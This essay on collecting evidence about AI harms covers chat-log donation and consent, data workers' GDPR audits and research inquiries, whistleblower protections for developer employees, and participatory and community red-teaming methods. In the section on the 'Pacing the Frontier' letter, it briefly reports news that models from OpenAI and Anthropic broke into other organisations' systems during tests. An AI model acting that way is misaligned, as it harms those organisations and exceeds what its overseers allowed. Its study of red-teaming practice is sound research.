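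The percentage of conversations that are affective can also differ from the percentage of users who have them. If 100 users had ten conversations each and 29 of the 1,000 conversations were affective, those 29 could come from as few as 3 users or as many as 29. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that found affective conversations concentrated among a small number of users, so Anthropic's 2.9% could come from a few people who rely heavily on Claude.

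The choice of categories can also hide a problem. In 9 of the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the user had developed pseudoscientific theories about topics such as faster-than-light travel. A program that sorts conversations by purpose might file these logs under science, even though the user was becoming seriously ill.

Such a count leaves several important questions open. Anthropic's figure gives the purpose of conversations but doesn't show whether they helped the user. OpenAI's figure covers signs of distress but not the cause, and a distressed person may have been just as unwell before opening the app. Moore and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the companies' figures indicate many more users are experiencing harm from chatbots. Neither figure covers what happened after the conversation, or what happened to people who never used the chatbot.

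A developer could answer some of these questions by inviting a random sample of users to a survey and, with their consent, linking their answers to their logs. It would also know how the people who didn't respond had used the product, so it could weight the results in a way that outside researchers cannot. Moore and colleagues make the more modest proposal that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers through secure repositories, and publish safety results whether or not they are favourable.

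### Consent and people in crisis

Chat logs contain the secrets of users' partners, parents and friends, who never agreed to take part, and a donor cannot consent on their behalf. Nguyen and colleagues paraphrased every quotation and ran all their language models on their own computers, so that no outside company received the conversations. Researchers can't always keep the data in-house. In the study that paid participants $75, OpenAI supplied the chatbot, so the consent form stated that the company would also process their messages.

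Payment can put pressure on people to stay in a study. Participants in the same study could withdraw at any time and have their data deleted, but they would lose the full $75 payment. Good consent also lets people set conditions on how their data is used. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* found that nearly everyone agreed to donate, but participants who could set conditions often limited which data the researchers could use, for what purpose and for how long.

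Consent is hardest to obtain from the people whose evidence matters most. Someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious and in danger may not be able to judge the risks of sharing months of conversation. Family members supplied some of the logs in Moore and colleagues' study, and one of the users had died by suicide. A family may have good reasons to want others to learn from a death, but the person who wrote the messages can no longer consent.

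Privacy also limits what other researchers can check. Moore and colleagues have published their codes and software but will not release the full logs, and Morrin and colleagues keep the written accounts private. Readers therefore have to trust both teams about the underlying records, as they would have to trust a developer. The researchers have a better reason for secrecy than developers do, since a few details could be enough to identify someone whose story has appeared in the press.

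Removing names also makes it harder to help respondents. Morrin and colleagues received no contact details, so they could not ask follow-up questions, confirm a diagnosis or offer help. In 30 of the accounts, the symptoms were continuing when the person filled in the form. Anyone who collects such reports needs staff who can read them quickly and contact respondents in danger before the identifying details are removed and the data go to researchers.

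## Gathering evidence from workers

A user sees only what an AI system does on the screen. Workers also see how companies build the system and what happens when an employer introduces it, although no single group sees all of this. Data workers know what labelling and moderation involve and how their employers treat them. Employees of developers know which tests the company ran and how managers responded to warnings. Workers whose employers introduce AI know how it changes the pace and content of their jobs.

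They also risk different things by speaking. A data worker on a short contract can lose the job without being dismissed, because the employer can let the contract run out, and a migrant may lose a work visa as well. An employee of a developer could lose company shares worth millions of dollars. Warehouse staff may get their shifts from the managers whose software they criticise.

### The Data Workers' Inquiry

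The Data Workers' Inquiry pays data workers to study their own workplaces. Its model is a list of 100 questions that Karl Marx sent to French workers in 1880 because he believed only they could fully describe their conditions. Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers from ten countries produced 21 works for the project, including reports, podcasts, comics and films.

Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, explain how they run research led by workers. The organisers interview candidates and discuss the risks with them. Each worker then chooses a research question, learns research methods, and interviews or surveys colleagues with an adviser's help. Workers get €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours of work, which is roughly what a junior researcher earns in Germany per hour. They also get a separate budget to pay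 the people they interview. A local lawyer checks each piece before publication. The worker remains its author and can use it in campaigns or in testimony to lawmakers.

Botlhokwa Ranta had moderated content for Meta in Nairobi as an employee of Sama, a data-labelling company based in San Francisco. She interviewed migrant women who had also worked at Sama about sexual violence and their dependence on work visas. A visiting academic would probably have found it much harder to win their trust. Ranta also learned that dismissed migrants were stranded in Nairobi, and she and the project's organisers helped set up a fund that paid for 11 women's new passports and flights home. But going over the stories retraumatised her, and the organisers brought in a therapist.

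The project can uncover problems that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about, but it can't show how common those problems are, because it deliberately recruits workers who are already active in unions, works councils or similar groups. The workers also don't fully control the project, since the organisers choose who takes part and raise the money. One organiser, Salim Wagner, acknowledges in *Rethinking the inquiry* that the method cannot erase the imbalance of power between academics and workers.

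### Requesting employment records under European law

Interviews can't recover the text of a contract the worker never received. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) obtained such documents through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Five former data workers took part as co-researchers. Three had worked for Teleperformance, an outsourcing company headquartered in Paris, and two for Sama, which has offices in the Netherlands. The paper lists the Sama workers under Nigeria, but their contracts are with a Kenyan company, so they probably worked in Kenya.

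The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that it also covers personal data that flows into or out of the EU, wherever the person lives, which would allow African workers to use it. The audit had six steps:

1. The workers searched their former employers' websites for privacy policies and contacts. Sama accepted requests by email. Teleperformance required an online form with preset options, and at one point sent a worker a broken link.
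2. They recorded the procedure and wrote tutorials for other workers.
3. Each worker listed the data they remembered the employer collecting.
4. With help from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss non-profit organisation, they asked each company to confirm that it held data about them. They then requested specific categories of data.
5. They sent up to three follow-up requests when a company withheld something. The exchange lasted from November 2024 to March 2025, although the law normally allows one month for a reply and up to three in complex cases.
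6. A sociologist went through each worker's files with that worker alone. The workers decided which documents to share, and the group compared these with one another and with their own experience.

Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied and the GDPR did not. They sent documents after the workers pointed to the companies' European operations. This doesn't settle whether the GDPR applies, so another employer could still refuse.

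| Worker | Employer | Main employment documents received |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Teleperformance | Appointment letter |
| W2 | Teleperformance | None; only a data retention policy and a data collection form |
| W3 | Teleperformance | Contract and offer letter |
| W4 | Sama | Contract, offer letter and confidentiality agreement, at first without 8 of its 17 clauses |
| W5 | Sama | Contract, scope of work, salary review and confidentiality agreement |

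Teleperformance told one worker that it had also held performance reviews, attendance records and camera footage, but that it deletes such data 12 or 20 months after an account is deactivated. Workers would therefore receive the most data if they made a request while still employed, although that is also when making one is riskiest for them.

The jobs described in the documents differed greatly from the actual work. Teleperformance hired W1 as a "customer representative", but W1 moderated content and trained new moderators. The only description of duties from Sama doesn't mention content moderation or traumatic material. Teleperformance paid W1 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $230. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of salary for meeting targets that the contracts don't specify. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year each time, then for one week.

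Sama's confidentiality agreement covers information about employees and the company's operations, lasts for five years after the job ends, and lets the company ask a court to order a worker to stop speaking. A moderator who describes her hours to a researcher could therefore breach it.

These contracts are unusually strong evidence because they come from the employers, who can't dispute them as easily as a former moderator's memory. However, a contract shows what an employer may demand, not what it demanded in practice. The workers also said that they had to stay until all tasks were finished, sometimes after public transport had stopped, but the only evidence for this is their own accounts. The audit covers too few people to show what is typical of either company.

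### Mapping the supply chain

The same seven authors and a data scientist also studied the wider industry in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026). They combined union members' knowledge of employers with information from company websites. They identified 17 companies and found data work in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The websites alone would not have revealed all of this, because outsourcing firms change their names and may describe data work as call centre services.

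The figures on company size are less reliable. They give Africashore more than three million employees, which can't be right for a company of this kind.

To find out about working conditions, the researchers wrote a questionnaire with the African Content Moderators Union, which sent it through its own network. Of the 81 people who responded, 83% were unemployed at the time. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya, and of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama. The questionnaire therefore mostly describes former moderators in Kenya, although the map covers the whole continent.

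Of the 58 respondents who answered the pay question, 72% earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. About 44% had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 61% said they worked that long. Fifty-two of 63 people reported fear of reprisal for speaking up, making it one of the most common problems.

### How workers learn about harmful content

Some data workers find tasks on crowdsourcing websites, where they can accept a job within seconds and may not know what it contains. Task designers decide how much to tell them. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, 16 in industry and 7 in universities, and found no common standard for what to disclose. Some gave explicit warnings about hate speech, while others thought a clear and honest description of the task was enough. One assumed that most workers were already used to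 harmful material from the internet.

The designers also differed in whether they wanted to hear from workers afterwards. One learned from a worker's comment that the task had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. Another had stopped collecting feedback, believing that workers would exaggerate their complaints. That decision leaves no record of the workers' evidence and comes close to what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, although the designer may have been mistaken rather than prejudiced.

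A companion study, *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2025), included 11 workers, 15 task designers and 3 crowdsourcing platform representatives. The researchers met everyone separately so that workers could speak freely about the people who hire them. Workers wanted specific warnings and control over what they saw, while designers worried that warnings would leave them with too few participants. One platform representative said that asking workers to opt in to sensitive tasks "gives the company or the employer some cover". Developers' model cards rarely mention labour, so they would not reveal this conflict.

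### Pressure on employees of developers

Employees of developers are better paid than moderators, but their contracts can also keep them quiet. Under a confidentiality agreement, employees may be able to say that they are worried but not give the details others would need to check whether they are right. A non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism but not praise, so former employees' public comments can be more favourable than their opinions.

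In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that the company backed down after press coverage. His willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that his predictions were right. Employees who stay and hold shares also have a financial reason to keep quiet, because a warning that damages the company lowers the value of those shares.

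The threat of dismissal is harder to assess from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The public can't tell which account is true, but colleagues may become more cautious either way. Many employees therefore speak only after they leave, when they are freer to talk but their knowledge is becoming outdated.

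Employees may also doubt that speaking up would achieve anything. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which every respondent from a leading AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Complete agreement is more likely in a small or self-selected group, so the result is weak evidence about employees in general.

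### Whistleblower protections in 2026

Whistleblower laws traditionally protect people who report lawbreaking. They offer little help to an employee who fears a danger that no law yet forbids, as 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, it has protected employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law, provided their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a false statement about a company's safety framework. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform the board every quarter.

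LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses:

- A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant danger to even one person.
- Contractors have no protection, although developers often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Outside evaluation companies have none either.
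- The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. An employee can also sue for damages.

SB 53 protects employees who report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not employees who go to a newspaper or a researcher. This is the most important limit for the public record, because a regulator could learn of a serious problem while the published evidence stayed the same.

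A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors as well as current and former employees. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it is still pending.

### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A signature shows that a person agreed with the text closely enough to support it, but not what that person has seen at work. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes news from the same month that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Some signatories may have had inside knowledge of such problems, while others may have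 read the same reports as everyone else. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern was widespread among employees, but any factual claim in it still needs its own source.

The number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agreed with the letter, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen it. The letter came from developers' employees, so it is also not evidence of the views of moderators at Sama or Teleperformance, who work on the same models for a different employer.

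The companies' own endorsement makes the letter harder to interpret. If employees knew about it when they signed, they had less to fear, so more of those who agreed could say so. But signing was then a weaker test of conviction, and some people may have signed to please their managers. The 13 people behind "A Right to Warn" were criticising their employers' secrecy, which took more courage than supporting a position the employer shares. A letter with the company's approval also can't show that staff are free to contradict the company. Anyone who cites the letter beside the similar statements executives made in September should not treat the two as independent.

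### Workers whose employers introduce AI

In July 2026 a Republican and a Democratic senator called for better data on how AI affects American workers. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) adds that, according to experts, the biggest effect may be a change in the tasks people do rather than mass unemployment. Employment statistics measure jobs and wages, so they would largely miss this change. Pew's surveys asked adults what they expected AI to do to jobs, which is a different question from how it has already affected their own jobs.

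*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) studies Amazon warehouse workers, whose employer tracks their work with software. It uses interviews, screenshots, images and observation notes to describe the tricks workers use to cope with the tracking. This kind of study can explain how software changes a job, but finding out how many workers it affects would require a survey.

Finding people to interview was difficult. Most of the workers the first author approached mentioned their non-disclosure agreement with Amazon or said they had no energy to talk, even though she offered to pay them. Publishing the results is also risky because managers can read about the tricks and try to stop them.

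A union or public agency could get more representative results by drawing a random sample from the payroll. The sample should include people who recently left, because a survey of current staff misses those who lost their jobs to the software or quit because of it. Usually only the employer has the complete list, so the survey would need the employer's cooperation or a legal order.

### Protecting sources and checking accounts

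Removing a worker's name is often not enough to protect them, because colleagues may recognise their voice or story. Three moderators in Germany made a podcast for the Data Workers' Inquiry about their employer, Telus Digital, and its client Meta. They used pseudonyms, distorted their voices, and spoke German because their accents in English might have given them away. Lawyers reviewed the recording because all three had signed strict confidentiality agreements. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan data worker, published under her own name but left out the names of the platforms she worked for.

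Withholding the names of workers and companies makes accounts harder to check. Readers can't ask an unnamed company for its response, and two anonymous accounts might come from the same person. A researcher can reduce this problem by verifying identities privately and telling readers how they were verified.

The best way to check workers' accounts is to compare them with documents, when documents exist. The moderators in the GDPR audit said managers had moved them between offices without notice, and their contracts gave the companies broad rights to relocate them. The contracts make the claim more believable but don't prove that a move happened on a particular day.

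Researchers can also combine several methods. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) used surveys, interviews, ten small focus groups, and observation of workers' groups on WhatsApp, Facebook and Telegram. If workers complain about the same pay delay in both private interviews and online groups, the interviewer's questions probably did not prompt the complaint.

Employers can supply evidence too. Tighanimine and colleagues describe how Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions, found that Sama initially met none of its standards. Sama then provided more evidence and made 24 policy changes, and its score rose to 5 out of 10 in 2023. The score fell to 3 in the next assessment. Asking the company gave it a chance to correct mistakes, and the later assessment tested whether the improvement lasted.

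Several studies may rely on the same few people. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a former Facebook moderator, co-wrote the GDPR audit and the supply chain map, and produced a piece for the Data Workers' Inquiry. Her evidence is valuable, but it is one person's account across all three projects.

### The objection that aggrieved workers are unrepresentative

Critics can fairly say that these studies draw mostly on workers with a grievance. The Data Workers' Inquiry requires involvement in organising, and the African questionnaire went out through a union. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of Kenyan data workers recruited through a workers' collective. None of these samples can show what share of all data workers are underpaid or afraid.

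But many important claims don't depend on a representative sample. One confidentiality agreement is enough to show that Sama used the terms in it, whatever the worker who provided it thinks of Sama. The conditions under study may also have caused a worker's grievance, so excluding everyone with a grievance would remove the people who experienced the worst conditions.

The union's respondents also did not describe everything as equally bad. Most of those from Majorel Kenya, now part of Teleperformance, said they worked their contracted hours. Former Sama workers included some of the lowest earners but also all nine respondents who earned more than $500 a month. People who only wanted to damage their former employers would probably have given less varied answers.

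Recruiting through employers can reach people who would never join a union, but it is likely to miss those whom a company has dismissed. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test content, recruited in 2023 partly through technology companies and their contractors. More than three quarters were full-time employees. The researchers didn't record respondents' employers, which protected the respondents but made it impossible to compare companies.

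Workers who don't take part are not necessarily satisfied. The Amazon workers who declined to be interviewed cited a legal agreement and exhaustion. If workers recruited through a union and workers recruited through employers report the same problem, the recruitment method is unlikely to explain it. If the two groups report it at different rates, the true rate may lie between them, but only a random sample that includes former workers could give a good estimate.

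## Gathering evidence from affected communities

Nobody has a list of everyone an AI system affects, the way a company has a payroll of its workers, and many of the people affected never see the system. For example, a welfare office has the address of a claimant whose application a program helped to assess, but no record of the neighbour who heard that the claimant had lost her benefits and decided not to apply.

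### Why people who don't use a system are hard to reach

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) distinguishes primary stakeholders, whom a system affects clearly and directly, from secondary stakeholders, whose connection to it is indirect. The claimant is a primary stakeholder even if only her caseworker uses the program. A Hollywood writer who fears that AI will take his job is a secondary stakeholder. Neither has an account with the developer or a feedback button.

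Ajmani and her co-authors list three conditions for meaningful participation, each dependent on the one before. People must be informed enough to decide whether to take part. They must consent, with a real chance to refuse. They must also have agency, the ability to influence what comes of their participation. People who don't use a system often fail to meet even the first condition, because they don't know the system exists.

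The study itself shows how hard recruitment is. It advertised in researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and forums for moderators, and interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. All of them had taken part in AI work or campaigning in the previous two years, so the interviews can't show what people without that experience know or want.

Ombudsmen, legal aid lawyers and civil society groups already hear from affected people, whether or not those people know that a computer played a part in their problem. De Troya and colleagues point out that people may not need technical or legal knowledge to realise that something has harmed them, but they often need it to prove their case. An organisation that sees many cases can notice patterns that a single claimant could not.

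These organisations also miss cases, because they hear mainly from people who complain. Someone who accepts a wrongful refusal never appears in their files. The files can show that a problem exists, but they can't show how common it is, for the same reason that volunteers' chat logs can't.

### Mapping a welfare program with an ombudsman's office

The Dutch study of an algorithm register shows how researchers can use this route. It concerns Avola, the program that advises the city's caseworkers on welfare benefits. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office, and one each from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. The study had five stages:

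1. The researchers interviewed the municipal employees about Avola and the register.
2. They drew a preliminary map of the people, documents and software involved in a benefits decision.
3. The ombudsman's staff and the civil society staff discussed what they expected from the register and what it lacked.
4. Six of the participants corrected printed copies of the map in two three-hour workshops, one for the municipality and one for the outsiders. Everyone worked alone for 40 minutes, with a worksheet of 11 questions, before comparing notes with the others. The researchers then merged the six maps.
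5. The researchers used the merged map for a safety analysis.

The analysis used a safety engineering method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits. They map who controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They then look for actions, or failures to act, that could lead to a loss, and work out how this might happen.

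Someone from the ombudsman's office raised the problem of out-of-date records. In one possible failure, Avola uses such a record and wrongly recommends a refusal. The caseworker trusts the recommendation because the program seems only to apply the law. A civil society participant added that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any disagreement with Avola in writing. The claimant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody compares complaints across cases, the developer never learns that the program has a fault.

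Civil society staff added complaint channels to the map that were missing from the register, and asked whether the city's risk assessments still applied to the current version of Avola. Municipal employees added the political bodies that approve such systems. The ombudsman's staff contributed least, because they think more about what happens to a person than about how a system works. One of them observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. Mapping therefore suits some kinds of knowledge better than others, and the ombudsman's staff might have contributed more through interviews or case files.

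These failures are possible, but the researchers don't document a claimant who lost benefits this way, and they found no evidence of rights violations in the city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. However, the assessment gave no error rate and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached". The public register records only that the city carried out the assessment. The researchers could read the assessment itself because the municipality cooperated, but other outsiders would have to file a freedom of information request. The next step could be to look for each failure in the ombudsman's case files and ask claimants about it.

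### Degrees of participation

Staff from the ombudsman's office and civil society groups in the Dutch study supplied information but had no say over Avola, while one of the municipal employees managed its development and maintenance. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked such differences in citizens' power over public decisions on a ladder with eight rungs. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the ladder to AI. The table groups the rungs and gives invented examples for a welfare program.

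| Rungs, from lowest to highest | What participants can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Listen while the organisers try to change their views | Officials explain to claimants why the program is fair |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Learn about a decision and comment on it, without power over the result | The city asks for comments, or gives a claimant one seat on a committee that can outvote her |
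| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Share the decision or make it themselves | The city can't change the program unless a claimants' council agrees |

According to Mushkani and his co-authors, AI projects usually go no further than informing or consulting people. A 2023 review by Fernando Delgado and colleagues had already found that projects differed greatly in how much say they gave participants.

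The ladder measures power, so a higher rung doesn't always mean better evidence. A city that consults a hundred claimants may learn more about its program's mistakes than one that shares decisions with a single organisation. But power affects which questions people get to answer. If the organisers have already decided to ask only whether a form is easy to read, claimants may never get to say that the deadline is impossible to meet. Standpoint theorists would expect affected people to contribute most when the questions are still undecided.

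### Where documented projects take place

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects. To qualify, a project needed an AI system and a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions about it. User tests that gave people no such influence were excluded. Because of these criteria, the map can't show what share of all AI projects involve affected people, and it includes few projects in which people had little influence. Communities led 39 of the projects, while only 6 were public consultations.

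North America and Europe account for 65 of the projects, or half. Asia has 11, or 8%, but nearly 60% of the world's population. Its representation ratio relative to population is about 0.14, although another 27 projects are global or cover several regions and may include Asian countries. The regional figures are also approximate. The United States and Canada have 48 projects in the country count, but North America has only 38 in the regional count, perhaps because the regional count puts some of these projects under "global" or "multi-region".

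Some of this imbalance comes from the search. Mushkani relied mainly on English and German web pages, so he could easily have missed a project that a Vietnamese village documented in Vietnamese. He says the map shows "documented legibility", meaning which projects leave traces an outsider can find.

People helped define the problem in 85 projects, took part in governance in 72 and took part in evaluation in 57. They helped train a model in 16 projects and develop one in 9. A project can count under several stages. Affected people thus seem to have more say over a system's purpose and oversight than over how engineers build it.

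It is unclear how many of the projects' claims have independent support. Every record has at least two sources and 112 have three, but Mushkani doesn't report who wrote them. A project's website and its funder's press release, for example, could both repeat the project leader's account. Mushkani gave the evidence his top grade for 98 projects and his lowest for 25. He also doesn't report how often participation changed a decision.

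### Recruitment and payment

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 AI projects found their participants and included interviews with five researchers. The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system or who produced data for it. Researchers usually approached participants first, most often through an organisation. Some projects knowingly left out people less directly connected to the system. For example, a team that built a tool for healthcare workers did not include patients.

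One interviewee left a group out of a study because the approvals and other arrangements could have added years to it. The interviewee later regretted this and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That is right if the aim is to discover problems rather than count them, since one patient can describe a danger that no doctor had thought of.

All five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew. This saves time and makes a reply more likely, but one of them warned that "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Contacting strangers often fails. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profit organisations and got no collaborations. The interviewees advised showing examples of earlier work, emphasising payment and explaining what the organisation could contribute. But an offer of money can look suspicious,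 since it may resemble a market research call. Some communities also distrust a researcher's university because of how it has treated them.

A realistic budget has to include payment for the participants, the organisation's staff and the organisation's own coordinating work. One interviewee said such projects are harder to fund than work on defence and security. Without funding, only people who can afford to volunteer their time will take part. Some projects also offered online sessions and flexible hours, which can help people who work shifts or look after children.

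Kim and colleagues want researchers to publish their failed recruitment attempts as well as the successful ones, so that readers can see which groups refused or never replied. A refusal can be informative, for instance if a tenants' association declines because an earlier study took its members' stories and gave them nothing in return.

Kim and colleagues' evidence has the same weakness they describe. They interviewed five researchers they already knew and did not interview the community organisations. The accounts of unanswered messages and disappointing collaborations therefore come only from researchers.

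### Language and the return of results

Translating the questions may not be enough to include people who speak another language. A translation can be accurate but still sound strange or rude, and a category such as "harassment" may cover different behaviour in different places. Mushkani recommends forms in several languages, editors who know a region, and paid reviewers from the communities concerned. These reviewers could also spot local projects that an English search would miss.

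Participants should also hear what researchers did with their contributions. Community groups told one of Kim and colleagues' interviewees that it was unacceptable for researchers to arrive, produce a paper and leave. Returning results is fair to participants and improves the evidence, because they can correct mistakes. Ajmani and colleagues did this on a small scale by telling interviewees how they had understood an answer and asking whether that was fair.

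A report that is useful to a community may look quite different from a research paper. Claimants might want a page in their own language, before the next deadline, explaining how to challenge a decision, while researchers need publications to advance their careers. Kim and colleagues' interviewees handled this tension mainly by building long-term relationships with organisations, in which a senior researcher stays in touch while students come and go.

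### Community red teaming

In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. Community red teaming invites people to look for harms they know from their own lives. For example, members of a tenants' association could ask a housing chatbot about letters like the ones their landlords send. They might notice that they would lose their home if they followed its advice, which an outside tester might miss because the answer is polite and well written.

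For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts for red teaming. None had worked specifically on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although some thought it would help. One suggested that scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists.

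The interviewees often didn't specify whose risk they were testing. They tended to imagine a general population and didn't consider groups such as children or older people separately. Those who reused existing collections usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. One team creating prompts about social stigma read papers and asked people outside the team which stigmas to include. It then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

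The choice of people who judge a model's answers also matters. Eight interviewees had other people, often students, colleagues or paid online workers, check some of the models' answers, and most of these interviewees had no particular criteria for choosing them. One interviewee who was working abroad struggled to decide whether prompts about cannabis were harmful because the law there differed from his home country's. Another noticed that a model answered the same health question harshly in English and dismissively in Chinese, a difference that a tester who knew only one of the languages would have missed.

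All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students, and only three of those who accepted the invitation worked in industry. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found the interviewees through public collections of prompts and papers, so the results don't show whom large developers consult in private. One interviewee, a researcher, had run test sessions in Spanish and Basque, which comes closer to the community approach.

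Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend building tests around particular communities and the situations in which they use a model. A tenants' association could first list the harms its members worry about, then hold whole conversations with the chatbot and judge the answers. Testing whole conversations can reveal failures that develop gradually, but 19 of the 22 interviewees had tested only single prompts.

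Such a test would produce examples of failure but not a failure rate, because the testers look for failures on purpose. It could also be unpleasant for people who have suffered the harm being tested, so they need pay and support, just as data workers do. The test improves the model only if the developer acts on what the testers find.

### Participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for exercises that invite people to take part but give them no real influence. The organisers gain approval for a decision they have already made. Ajmani and colleagues describe a review which found that some researchers had tried to "fix" participants' opinions rather than engage with them. If a company writes that it "consulted affected communities", readers may assume that those communities agreed with the result.

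Consultation can produce useful evidence even when participants have no power over the system. In the Dutch study, people with no say over Avola still helped the researchers find possible failures. This is a good reason to consult people in order to learn, but it doesn't justify presenting their help as approval.

Organisers can also point to practical limits. A hospital can't let a public vote decide whether a diagnostic program is accurate, and someone has to be legally responsible for the program. Mushkani and colleagues accept that technical oversight and legal accountability may restrict participation in medicine or criminal justice. But patients could still help decide which errors are worst, or whether the hospital should use the program.

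Some organisers also lack money and staff. In the Dutch city, the people responsible for the rights assessment did not have the capacity to involve citizens. De Troya and colleagues warn outsiders not to dismiss such efforts as insincere. Organisers in this position could at least report when no citizens took part, so that readers don't mistake a limited exercise for a broad one.

Documentation can help settle whether a charge of participation-washing is fair. Mushkani wants each project team to state at which stage people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced, and how their input led to those decisions. A team that can't document the last two may still have learned something, but it has little basis for claiming that participants had influence.

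These questions also apply to citizens' panels, in which members of the public study a subject and make recommendations. According to Mushkani and colleagues, the use of juries and similar groups in AI is still at an early stage and hard to carry out on a large scale. Because a panel usually produces written recommendations, its influence is easier to check than an informal workshop's. The organisers could publish their plans before the panel meets, then respond to each recommendation, giving reasons for any they reject. If the panel asked for a change to a model, an outside evaluator could run the same tests on the model before and after the change.

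A change may also fail to last. Three of the five people Kim and colleagues interviewed said that programs they had built for non-profits were no longer in use, because the researchers had moved on or the organisation had changed how it collected data. Some of the organisations had benefited in other ways, such as by keeping better records. A check on a panel's influence should therefore cover both the announced change and what happens a year later.

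### Simulated stakeholders

Since recruitment is slow and expensive, some researchers have language models play the part of affected people. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, built a tool that does this in three stages:

1. The tool starts with a list of roles, such as developer, user and regulator. A language model takes on each role and names others who affect the system or feel its effects. This repeats until no new roles appear or the tool reaches a set limit.
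2. The tool connects the roles in a network, based on which roles named which others, and the simulated people suggest risks to one another.
3. The tool ranks the risks by the position in the network of the roles that raised them.

The ranking that worked best used betweenness centrality, which measures how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. An ombudsman who provides the only connection between claimants and software developers would therefore score high. The idea is that people in such positions notice problems that neither side sees alone.

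The researchers tested the tool on chatbot companions. On a five-point scale, its risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those from a single language model, and were no less plausible or severe. The researchers then asked 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries, in 11 teams, to think of risks. Some teams started from the tool's list and others from a list by 45 AI practitioners. The teams that started from the tool's list identified more risks overall, including more that affect society as a whole and more that arise from how people interact with chatbots.

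This is fairly good evidence that such a list can help people think. It doesn't show that simulating people reproduces what real people know, because the practitioners' list didn't come from affected communities either. A fairer test would compare the tool's list with one written by people harmed by chatbot companions. A longer list also isn't necessarily better, since some of the risks may never occur.

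The network's connections come from a language model's predictions of what one role would say about another. A high score for the simulated ombudsman therefore reflects the model's picture of Dutch or American society, which may be wrong. The tool also merges roles with similar descriptions to keep the list short. It might combine foster parents with parents, although a child welfare program could treat them very differently.

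Most importantly, a simulated claimant has not lost any benefits. Testimony is evidence because the speaker saw or experienced something, and others can ask her when it happened or compare her account with a letter. A language model playing a claimant can produce a convincing date and letter for an event that never happened. Its output comes from the model and the texts it draws on, which may contain little from the people it imitates. Counting ten simulated claimants as ten claimants would raise the representation ratio for claimants even though no claimant had said anything.

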